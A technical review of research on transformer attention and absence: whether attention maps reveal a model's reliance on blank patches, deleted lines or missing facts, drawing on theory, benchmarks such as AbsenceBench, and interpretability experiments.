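Under these conditions, training provably reaches zero error on new images, given enough examples. The total attention weight on patches of the winning pattern approaches a value just below 1, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training steps. In a simulation with 50 patches per image, half of them relevant, this total rose close to 1.

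Trained attention also reduces the number of examples needed. If the share of relevant patches halves, the bound on the number of examples grows about fourfold with trained attention and about sixteenfold with the attention frozen at its starting point. Both bounds give a number that is sufficient but may not be necessary, though the simulations followed both closely. Li and colleagues also pasted small photographs onto pictures of plants and trained a five-layer vision transformer on them. Accuracy rose as they removed more of the background patches, so irrelevant patches also reduce accuracy in a deeper model, but this experiment did not measure how the model distributed its attention.

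In the theorem's model, training has no general bias against empty regions, because it moves attention towards the patterns that decide the label, whatever they look like. Attention would leave a blank patch if it were one of the irrelevant patterns, and concentrate on it if it were one of the two deciding patterns. The theorem excludes only blank patches that are zero vectors, because it requires every patch to have length 1.

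In a medical scan, the informative patches may be few, faint and in a different place each time. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) models this case and compares the tokens to patches of a CT scan with a possible lesion. Every token contains random noise, and only in positive examples do a few randomly placed tokens also contain a fixed signal of strength $\theta$. An attention layer with a learned query pools the tokens, and a linear classifier classifies the result.

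With the best possible settings and very many tokens $L$, this model can classify perfectly if the strength $\theta$ stays above $\sqrt{2\log L}$ by some fixed proportion. A linear classifier without attention needs $\theta$ to grow faster than $\sqrt L$. For 196 tokens, $\sqrt{2\log L}$ is about 3.2 and $\sqrt L$ is 14, although the theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs.

Two gradient steps are enough to find a useful query. With all parameters starting at zero, the first step changes only the classifier, for the same reason as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's task. The second step gives the query a component along the signal. With more training examples, the query and the signal lie almost on the same line, but they may point in opposite directions. The loss on a positive example falls if tokens that resemble the signal gain weight, while the loss on a negative example falls if noise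 tokens that happen to resemble the signal lose weight. If negative examples contribute more to the query's gradient, the query points away from the signal, and the attention map would be darkest on the lesions.

Barnfield and colleagues give an exact condition for the direction in terms of the class balance, the signal and the step sizes. When positives are the minority and the loss is logistic, a large enough first step on the classifier's bias prevents the reversal. In their simulations with 1,000-dimensional tokens, the alignment matched the prediction and attention made fewer test errors than either linear classifier, though it can make more when the query is poorly aligned. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) studies similar data without labels. It proves that a query trained to maximize the length of the pooled output also finds the signal's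 direction, again only up to its sign.

"Informative" in these results means informative about the training label, which can be wrong. Sakamoto and Sato study examples with one relevant token, some weakly relevant tokens and some that contain only noise, and they flip a fraction of the labels. They train only the attention and keep the output layer fixed. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the number of examples, training fits the correctly labelled examples but not the flipped ones. With a weaker signal, it fits both. On a mislabelled example, attention first shifts away from the relevant token and then concentrates on a weakly relevant token that points to the wrong class.

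The model can still classify new examples correctly in that case, but only after much longer training. In a simulation with even more noise, the attention sometimes fitted a flipped label by selecting a token of pure noise, and accuracy on new examples fell to 87%. In an image, a patch with faint random texture could serve as such a token, but a zero input could not, because it has no individual pattern for the query to memorise.

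### How sharp the attention becomes

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) show in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* that a well-trained model need not have sharp attention, although proofs of concentration might suggest otherwise. Their model predicts the next token from a sequence that mixes distinct tokens, which occur in only one class of sequence, with common tokens, which occur in all classes. For the proof, they assume that distinct tokens of different classes are perpendicular, and that the common tokens average to zero and are perpendicular to all the distinct ones. A background made entirely of zero vectors meets both conditions on the common tokens.

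With all parameters starting at zero, training then reduces to two growing numbers. One, $\mu_{OV}$, measures how strongly the values signal the class. The other, $\mu_{QK}$, is the score of the distinct tokens. With $m$ distinct and $n$ common tokens in a sequence, the distinct tokens' total weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}}}{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}} + n}.$$

Each common token adds exactly 1 to the denominator, as a zero patch does. With $M$ classes and a learning rate $\eta_{QK}$ for the query and key parameters, the score grows at a rate

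$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{dt} \;\propto\; \eta_{QK}\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}}{e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1}.$$

The rate is zero while the values carry no information, and it is small when $\alpha$ is close to 0 or 1. It also shrinks as the denominator grows, which happens as the predictions become correct. Attention can therefore stop sharpening because the rest of the model has solved the task. Until the attention saturates, $\mu_{OV}$ grows like the logarithm of training time, and $\mu_{QK}$ grows like the square of that logarithm times the ratio of the two learning rates.

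Vashisht and Ramaswamy simulated these equations with five distinct and 50 common tokens per sequence. When the query and key parameters learned 100 times as fast as the output and value parameters, the distinct tokens ended up with nearly all the attention weight. When the query and key parameters learned 100 times more slowly than the others, attention stayed close to an even split, which would give the distinct tokens 9% of the weight. The loss fell to zero in both cases.

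They then trained language models on three tasks for which people had marked the relevant words, once with a single learning rate and once with a higher rate for the query and key parameters. The question-answering model had six layers and the other two had one.

| Task | Increase in query-key learning rate | Cases with a large share of attention on relevant words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
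| Question answering | 20 times | 12.7% → 43.0% | 56.1 → 56.9 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100 times | 41.7% → 76.9% | 92.4 → 93.4 |
| Hate speech detection | 30 times | 0% → 43.5% | 55.7 → 56.9 |

The attention changed a great deal with little change in test scores. A training setting that has little effect on a model's accuracy can therefore affect how dark the background of its attention maps looks.

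### What the proofs leave out

These theorems all concern a single attention layer that works directly on the input. Tokens in later layers need not represent the patches they started from, so a theorem about weight on informative tokens does not carry over to weight on informative regions of the image. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also leave out layer normalisation and the small networks between attention layers, both of which can make blank patches easier to detect.

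The models also lack residual connections, which Li and colleagues name as future work. Without them, a patch can affect the output only through attention, so if the output depends on a particular patch, the model has to give that patch some weight. In a full transformer, a patch's content can reach the output by other routes, so low weight in one layer is weaker evidence that the output doesn't depend on that patch.

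Two of the data models include missing patterns, but only as the default answer. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's ideal solution, the target symbol has a value of 2, every other symbol has a value of 0, and the model subtracts a constant 1. A word with the target gives 1 and a word without it gives −1, so the answer "absent" comes entirely from the constant. When the target is absent, the model spreads its attention evenly over symbols whose values are zero. None of the proofs covers a task in which the model has to find where something is missing.

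The theorems also do not determine where attention should go when no position helps. If all values align equally with the error, every score gradient is zero, so training on that input does not change the scores. The softmax weights must still sum to one. In Barnfield and colleagues' negative examples, most of the weight goes to the noise tokens that happen to match the query best, so the brightest patch on the attention map of a healthy scan would be an accidental match.

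## Experiments in which the evidence is something missing

Suppose a model has to tell a complete ring from a ring with a gap on its right side. The two images differ only at the gap, but a single attention head can solve the task while giving the gap less than 1% of its attention weight.

Place eight patches evenly around the ring, starting at the far right. Their horizontal coordinates are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. Let an inked patch score 3 and a blank one 0, and let each patch's value be its horizontal coordinate, which a position embedding could supply. On the complete ring, every patch gets 12.5% of the weight and the coordinates cancel, so the output is 0. When the right-hand patch is blank, the seven inked coordinates add up to −1, and

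$$\text{output} = \frac{20.09 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1}{7 \times 20.09 + 1} \approx -0.135 .$$

A later layer only has to check whether the output is clearly negative. Each inked patch now has 14.2% of the weight and the gap has 0.7%, so the map shows seven equally bright squares and a dark one. The gap contributes +0.007, which makes the output slightly less negative. The inked patches make the output negative, because nothing on the right now offsets the patch on the far left. The eight values are the same in both images, so only the weights encode the answer, an effect known as a combinatorial shortcut.

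In the causal sense, the model clearly used the gap, since filling it with ink moves the output back to 0 and changes the answer. But the gap's weight is a poor guide to this, as other scores for the ink show:

| Score of an inked patch | Weight on the gap | Output for the ring with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 74% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7% | −0.135 |
| 6 | 0.04% | −0.142 |

The complete ring gives 0 in every row. If ink and blanks score the same, the gap gets an eighth of the weight, but the head cannot detect it. Heads with ink scores of −3 and 3 can both solve the task, though their maps are close to opposites. So the gap can be dark on the attention map even when the model's answer depends entirely on it. The arithmetic doesn't show which solution training would produce, or whether trained models detect missing things at all.

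### Missing lines in text

Much of the evidence on that second point comes from language models. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document followed by a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 test items, all of which a simple program could solve, use poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The two versions together average about 5,000 tokens. The score is F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists a line that is still there.

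Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%, both in their reasoning modes. Pull requests were hardest, with no model above 40%. The same generation of models did very well on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which ask a model to find an out-of-place sentence hidden in a long text. Mixtral-8x7B had a perfect score on such a test at a similar length but scored only 14.7% here.

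The two kinds of test differ in more than whether text is added or removed, so Fu and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and pull requests as often as they had deleted lines. Three models scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. The inserted lines were probably easier to spot than lines in the style of the poem, because they were off-topic.

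Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause. A deleted line leaves no position behind, so there is no key for a query to match. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The average scores rose for all three models:

| Model | Lines deleted | Underscores in their place | "Missing line" in their place |
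|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The gains are large, and they fit the hypothesis. But besides supplying a key, a placeholder shows where each omission is, which would help a person comparing two long poems just as much. The words helped more than the underscores in all three models, although both supply keys, so the meaning of the marker probably matters too. Fu and colleagues did not measure attention weights, and they present their account as an initial hypothesis.

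The missing line also has keys, because it is still in the original document, but it has no match in the copy. The original comes first in the prompt, so in a model with causal masking its tokens cannot attend to the copy. The model has to make the comparison later, while it processes the copy or writes its answer. This is harder than finding a sentence that stands out, but attention does not make it impossible. The tested models scored between 18.5% and 96.0% on number sequences, a range that is difficult to explain by a limit that all transformers share.

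When Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines between none and half, models did worse on documents with fewer deletions. The researchers suspect that a long run of missing lines is easier because the model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted, while scattered single omissions keep interrupting the copying.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Placeholders only help someone who knows where information is missing. In medicine this is usually not known. AI systems draft notes from recorded consultations, and a second model, called a judge, checks each note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such judges notice omissions, using 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact that the transcript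 establishes, and in the other 202 it was an added or altered statement.

The eight judge designs tested differed in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how often it was asked. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with 0.5 equal to chance. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it had been omitted. For omissions, the best design reached 0.69 when the fact had disappeared completely, but 0.53 when a second mention of it remained elsewhere in the note. When the judges saw one note at a time, as in real use, none of the designs could separate incomplete notes from complete ones without too many false alarms.

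Rewording the question and taking several votes changed how often judges raised an alarm, but didn't make the alarms accurate enough to be useful. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note worked better, though most omissions still went unnoticed. One version, which used a series of separate model calls, flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. Another, which used a single call, flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones.

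Fox and colleagues explain the improvement in much the same way as the placeholder result: a listed fact gives the model something to check, which the open question "is anything missing?" does not. Their experiments support this more directly, because a list of facts doesn't reveal which fact is absent. But compute also explains part of the improvement. The eight designs had no reasoning budget, and without one, the prompt behind the single-call version scored only 0.55 on omissions. Fox and colleagues didn't measure attention either.

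### From deleted lines to blank patches

These results only partly apply to images. Deleting a line of text shortens the sequence and moves every later token up, but an empty image patch keeps its place and still has a key that a query can match. In this way it is more like the row of underscores than the deleted line. If the lack of a position were the whole problem, models should notice missing things more easily in images than in text.

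For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from each of 452 photographs of ordinary objects. They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the unedited pictures, but for only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 47%, and all nine models missed the same 73 items. Three human annotators answered correctly 98% of the time, but this figure is inflated because Luo and colleagues re-edited any picture that a majority of the annotators got wrong.

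Here the removal left every position in place, and the models still made many errors, so a missing position cannot be the only reason models overlook absences. Many errors also persisted when Luo and colleagues gave the models explicit text about the absence to attend to, by telling them that an object detector had failed to find the part. Every model improved, and the message helped most when it came after the model's first answer, but even then 44% to 85% of the original errors remained.

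A model may encode the information without using it in its answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model with public weights, a linear classifier trained on the internal vectors could separate edited from unedited pictures from the second layer onwards. It scored between 0.89 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own immediate answer scored 0.82. Luo and colleagues caution that the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the absence. This concern is serious because the annotators rated visible editing flaws at 2.8 out of 5 on the edited pictures and 1.4 on the originals.

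The editing tools filled the hole with plausible surroundings, so the patches where the handlebar had been contained ordinary background, and none of these pictures has a numerically blank region. The results are therefore at least as much about the models' expectations about objects as about how they handle blank regions.

### Neurons that respond to absence

Other experiments look for the effect of absence inside a network. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a causal definition, in which a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. The concept can be any family of patterns with this effect, such as pictures of dog snouts.

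Such a neuron needs two ingredients: a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, and a source of positive activation that keeps the neuron active when the concept is missing. If $p$ is the positive supply and $c$ is the detector's response, the neuron computes

$$z = \max(0,\; p - c).$$

With $p = 1$, the neuron's activation is 1 when the concept is absent and 0 when the detector responds with 1. The supply can come from another concept, from an average over the previous layer, or from a bias. The ring example fits this pattern once we reverse the sign of the head's output, because ink on the left then provides the supply and ink on the right cancels it.

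Hesse and colleagues first built a small network by hand, modelled on motion-detecting cells in the fruit fly. One of its outputs subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, so it is high only if right-to-left motion is absent. They explained this output with Integrated Gradients, a method that compares an input with a baseline and divides the resulting change in output among the pixels. For a sequence with only left-to-right motion, the method highlighted that motion but did not show that right-to-left motion would have reduced the output.

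A trained network produced the same result. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels and had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to report whether it was there. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green, as in the construction. Adding a green pixel lowered this output's average activation from 0.22 to −0.11. Integrated Gradients again credited only the coloured pixels that supplied the positive activation.

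This toy network is close to the case of a blank patch. Its layers have no biases and treat each pixel separately, so a black pixel, whose value is zero, passes nothing on, even though the correct answer depends on each of those pixels not being green. Integrated Gradients cannot show this dependence with the baseline of zeros that Hesse and colleagues used, because a pixel's attribution is proportional to its difference from the baseline, and every black pixel therefore gets zero. Like attention maps, Integrated Gradients can leave a blank region dark even when the answer depends on it.

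#### Evidence from ImageNet models

To look for encoded absences in full-sized networks, Hesse and colleagues found the 100 images that most activated each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48 by 48 pixel crop into a corner of each image and measured the activation again. The crop was either random or one of those that activated that neuron or channel least.

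| Network | No crop | Random crop | Least-activating crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The effect is strong in the first two networks, which are convolutional. In ResNet-50, 2,036 of 2,048 channels responded differently to the two kinds of crop. Features of one class often suppressed channels that mattered for a similar class. For instance, a channel that helped identify Border Collies responded least to crops of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

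The evidence for the vision transformer is weaker. Its class token barely reacted to the pasted crops, so Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest activation among all tokens instead. The pasted tokens alone can lower that minimum without affecting the class token, which the classifier reads. Even so, 615 of 768 neurons showed a significant difference.

Suppressing neurons changed ResNet-50's predictions in one test, but much less often than an initial comparison suggested. Pasting eight least-activating crops along the border of an image changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random crops. But these crops can also add positive evidence for a class, as a crop of a Leonberger does for the class Leonberger. When Hesse and colleagues prevented any activation from rising above its original level, so that the crops could only suppress, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%.

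#### Attribution on images of other classes

Hesse and colleagues propose a simple remedy called non-target attribution. To find which absences support class A, they compute the attribution for class A on images of other classes. Some of those images are likely to contain the missing concept, which shows up as a region with negative attribution. The method gave negative attribution to the right-to-left motion in the motion example and to the green pixel in the toy network.

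Hesse and colleagues tested whether this idea is useful in practice on photographs of skin lesions. In the original dataset, many benign lesions appear with a colourful patch, which a model can use as a shortcut. They exaggerated the problem by adding such a coloured marker to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A common correction penalises the model during training if the marker has a high attribution for the class "benign". However, the model can still classify a lesion as malignant because there is no marker. Their extended correction therefore also penalises the marker's attribution for "malignant", measured on the benign images.

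| Training method | Accuracy with no markers | Accuracy with markers on malignant images only | Accuracy on those malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Correction for presence | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Correction for presence and absence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

On images without markers, the extended correction performed as well as a model that had never encountered the bias. The last column suggests that the marker still had a strong influence, because the corrected model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a marker and only 43% with one. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the correction removes the bias. The methods ranked in the same order with a vision transformer, but the differences were smaller, with scores of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.74 without markers.

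A single heatmap of a malignant image could not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut was the lack of a marker, which had no particular location in the image. Non-target attribution can't be applied directly to attention maps, because it needs a method that produces signed results for each class. Attention weights are never negative, and the class token's weights are the same whichever class is being explained. Non-target attribution also takes more computation, roughly twice as much in the skin-lesion experiment, and the amount rises with the number of classes.

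Blacking out pixels is an ambiguous way to represent absence in natural photographs, because black pixels can carry meaning themselves. A model that responds to a black region may be reacting to the lack of some object or to the presence of something black, such as a shadow or a dark coat. Hesse and colleagues note that an earlier method for explaining images through missing information was limited to black-and-white digits, where black pixels can stand for absence.

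### Absence rules in attention heads

The experiments of Hesse and colleagues don't examine attention weights. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) study how attention in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can encode an absence. They split each attention head's output into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few recurring directions. They then looked for the pairs of tokens that raise or lower each feature.

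One feature in the first layer responds at the end of web addresses. When the current token is "com", the attention head attends to the earlier token "://", whose value increases the feature's activation. If "twitter" appears earlier in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the activation weakens. The feature therefore indicates a web address without "twitter" in it. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and call a token like "twitter" a distractor.

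The match with the query is 0.097 for the distractor, "twitter", and 0.079 for "://", so the distractor attracts more attention. Per unit of attention, the value of "://" raises the feature by 0.119, while that of "twitter" lowers it by only 0.007. The distractor therefore suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention from "://". Blank patches with zero values reduce the output in the same way, through the softmax denominator. Hesse and colleagues also mention normalisation as one way a network could encode an absence.

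An attention map of this head would be misleading in both cases. When "twitter" is present, the map highlights it even though its value hardly matters. The map highlights "://" when "twitter" is absent, but doesn't show that the feature also depends on that absence.

Friedman and colleagues found distractors for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for a larger share in later layers. They based these counts on the model's weights, which show that a distractor could weaken a feature but not how often it does. In real text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a feature's main pattern also contained its distractor, and the feature's activation was weaker on average in those passages. To test for a causal effect in the first layer, they put the distractor in front of passages that activated a feature. The activation fell, and it fell further with each added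 copy, up to the maximum of four they tried.

They also note that people usually interpret features by looking at the examples that activate them most. Such examples rarely contain the distractor, so people using this method tend to overlook absence rules.

### The missing experiment on zero-valued patches

No published experiment appears to have trained an attention model on a task where an exactly zero-valued patch decides the answer, and then measured the attention weight on that patch. Existing studies cover parts of this. The green-pixel network's input images have zero-valued pixels and a label that depends on absence, but the network has no attention. The GPT-2 study measures how attention encodes an absence, but in text, where every token has content.

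For images, *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) comes closest. It adds 50 learned vectors to a pretrained vision transformer and plots their average attention to the 256 patches of an example image in each layer. In the early layers, the attention has a tiled pattern that resembles the pretraining data. In the later layers, it concentrates on the patches relevant to the new task. This agrees with the theory that training moves attention towards informative positions, but the experiment compares relevant patches with irrelevant ones, and none of them are zero-valued.

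The ring task would make a suitable experiment. To separate the effect of zero input from that of a plain appearance, one version would need a background that is exactly zero after normalisation, and another would need a different uniform colour. The position of the gap would also have to vary, so that the model could not learn to attend to one place. Training several models from different starting points would show how often the gap is bright in their attention maps and how often it is dark. Filling the gap with ink would confirm that their answers depend on it.

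## Experiments on whether attention weights show what a model uses

Most experiments that test whether attention weights indicate importance use text, or simple images in which every position has content. They are still relevant to blank positions because they show how a position with little weight can affect the output.

### The 2019 exchange

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested a design common before transformers. An LSTM, a network that processes text word by word and keeps a running memory, reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer averages these vectors, and a classifier uses the average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries.

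Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was based on how much the output changed when each word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews, tau was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. When they replaced the LSTM with a step that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was at least 0.65 on every classification task.

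Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlation by mixing words before attention weighs them. A word with almost no weight can then affect the output through the vector of a neighbour with a large weight. Vision transformers mix patches in a similar way from the first layer onwards.

In their second test, they kept the word vectors and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", and moving it to "was" left the prediction the same. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset.

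The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model found signs of diabetes, rearranging the weights changed its prediction, probably because a few words that indicate diabetes decide these cases. When it found none, very different weights could give the same answer. "No diabetes" depends on those words being absent, so it matters little how the model spreads its attention over the remaining words, though a heatmap of the summary would still highlight some of them.

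Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had constructed separately for each text. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They then ran four tests of their own:

- They replaced attention with an even average. On one news task the F1 score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task reveals little about attention. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
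- They trained the same model from eight random starting points. On diabetes, the weights for negative summaries already varied widely between runs.
- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with even weights.
- They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. It matched the original F1 scores on all four remaining datasets, though its attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's alternatives did. When used to guide the simpler network, such weights did worse than the original ones on three of the four datasets.

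The third test shows that learned weights contain information about which words matter. But different maps can accompany the same predictions, so a single map is not necessarily faithful, meaning it may not match what causes the output. This is especially true of the negative diabetes summaries, where the answer depends on something missing and the map depends partly on the random starting point.

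### Deciding positions that score below the background

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built a task in which the correct position is known. Each input is a mosaic of one segment that determines the label and eight background segments. The model scores every segment, averages the segments using the softmax of the scores as weights, and classifies the average.

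In a version with three classes and two numbers per segment, the trained model classified every mosaic correctly but gave the deciding segment the highest weight in only about 67% of them. The deciding segment scored above the background in two of the classes and usually below it in the third. The average for the third class was therefore mostly background, but it still differed enough from the other two averages for a linear classifier to recognise it. Training did not find a scoring rule that always ranked the deciding segment first, although one existed.

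A model could treat an empty box on a form like the third class. If it gives high scores to ticks and crosses, it can recognise "no mark" from an average that contains neither, and the empty box stays dark on the attention map.

Pandey and colleagues found two other ways to get the same result. Sometimes no linear scoring rule can rank every deciding segment first, but a wrong rule still gives correct answers when paired with a matching classifier. In other cases the classifier is powerful enough to work from an almost even average of the segments, so training does little to improve the attention.

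The problem was milder with mosaics of nine small photographs, in which one photograph showed a car, a plane or a bird and the other eight showed other things. The standard model classified 95.0% of the mosaics correctly and gave the deciding photograph the highest weight in 79.8%. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, raised the 79.8% to 91.4% without reducing accuracy. A training penalty on spread-out weights made the attention more concentrated, but the deciding photograph still had the highest weight in only 80.0% of mosaics, so concentrating attention doesn't necessarily make the map more accurate.

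### Weights that carry the answer themselves

The attention head that detects a gap in a ring uses a combinatorial shortcut, since only its weights carry the answer. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. In the paper's extreme example, a model attends to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then classify the text by which end has the weight, regardless of the words.

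To show that training can produce such a shortcut, they built a film review classifier whose query depended on the whole review, but whose attention could go only to the first five words and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". These letters were the same in every review and contained no information about the film, so a map of importance should show them as unimportant.

| Layers after attention | Review | Weight on A | Weight on B, C and D | Total on the letters |
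|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Simple sum | Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Trainable network | Positive | 16.1% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| Trainable network | Negative | 1.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

The model used the letters as signals. It processed the review while forming the query and put the weight on "A" or on the other letters accordingly, and the later layers detected which letters dominated. The figures are averages of ten runs on the training data. Bai and colleagues suggest that the runs agreed because the fixed word vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three letters are slightly closer to "bad".

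This setup almost forces the shortcut, because information from words after the fifth could reach the classifier only through the attention weights. The experiment shows that a model learns the shortcut when it is useful, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models rely on it. In later layers, though, the class token of a vision transformer is in a similar position, because its query already contains information from the whole image.

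Both usual readings of the map fail here. The bright letters contain no information about the film, and the words after the fifth can determine the prediction through the query even though they get no attention weight. A blank patch could serve the same role as a letter even if its value vector were zero, because moving weight onto it would shorten the output vector, and later layers could detect that.

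Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first trains the later layers with random attention weights, freezes those layers and only then trains the attention, so that the later layers cannot learn to use the pattern of weights as a code. The second gives some training examples more importance than others, so that the pattern of weights no longer predicts the label. Both improved the explanations in their tests.

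Conversely, a model can produce different outputs with nearly identical attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model that has been told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the word was hardest to avoid, the forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way, although they reverse the meaning of the instruction. These figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

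### Weight multiplied by size

A bright position can contribute little if its value vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a way of drawing maps. For a token $t_j$ with attention weight $a_j$, they measure the length of the vector that the head actually adds to its output:

$$a_j\,\lVert f(t_j)\rVert, \qquad f(t_j) = W_O\,(W_V t_j + b_V),$$

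where $b_V$ is the value bias and $W_O$ is the matrix that the head applies to its output.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to its separator token, which only marks where a passage ends. The team found that the separator's transformed vectors were short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for the class token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Multiplying the vectors by their weights generally left the separator with a small contribution. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add.

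BERT also reduces the contribution of common words more through vector length than through attention. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

Norm-based maps can therefore correct for a blank region that looks misleadingly bright, but they are less useful for one that looks dark. In an average BERT head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, so a position with a twentieth of another's weight would normally stay dark. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, which is enough to make a position brighter than one with ten times its weight.

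A zero input causes two further problems. Without a value bias, the blank's transformed vector is zero, so the map shows no contribution from it, even if many such blanks together have greatly shortened the output vector. With a value bias, the blank's transformed vector is $W_O b_V$, and the map attributes a share of this vector to the blank. But the value bias adds the same constant to the output however attention is distributed, so this contribution doesn't depend on the blank.

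### Where attention does track use

Attention maps are stronger evidence of what a model uses when all the visual information has to pass through the attention weights. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built game-playing agents this way in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. A convolutional network with a memory turns each frame of an Atari game into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Four attention heads each return one weighted sum of the cells to a controller, which receives no other visual input. The controller generates the queries for these heads from its own state at the previous step.

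To test whether the low-weight cells mattered, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of a head's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. The agents' performance did not drop in *Breakout*, *Ms. Pacman*, *Seaquest* or *Space Invaders*. This is direct evidence that the trained agents did not need the content of the low-weight cells. It is less direct evidence about regions of the screen, because the convolutional network has already spread information between neighbouring cells.

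The same agents put high weight on some empty places. In *Breakout*, the agent attends to a point in the ball's path before the ball arrives, and the paddle moves when the ball crosses that point. In *Space Invaders*, two such points follow the ship, one on each side, and the ship dodges when a bullet reaches one of them. Mott and colleagues call these points trip-wires. Each cell's key includes a fixed code for its location, so a query can select a place regardless of what it contains. Here, high weight on a blank spot probably means the agent uses the fact that the spot is empty, though this interpretation comes from watching the agents play.

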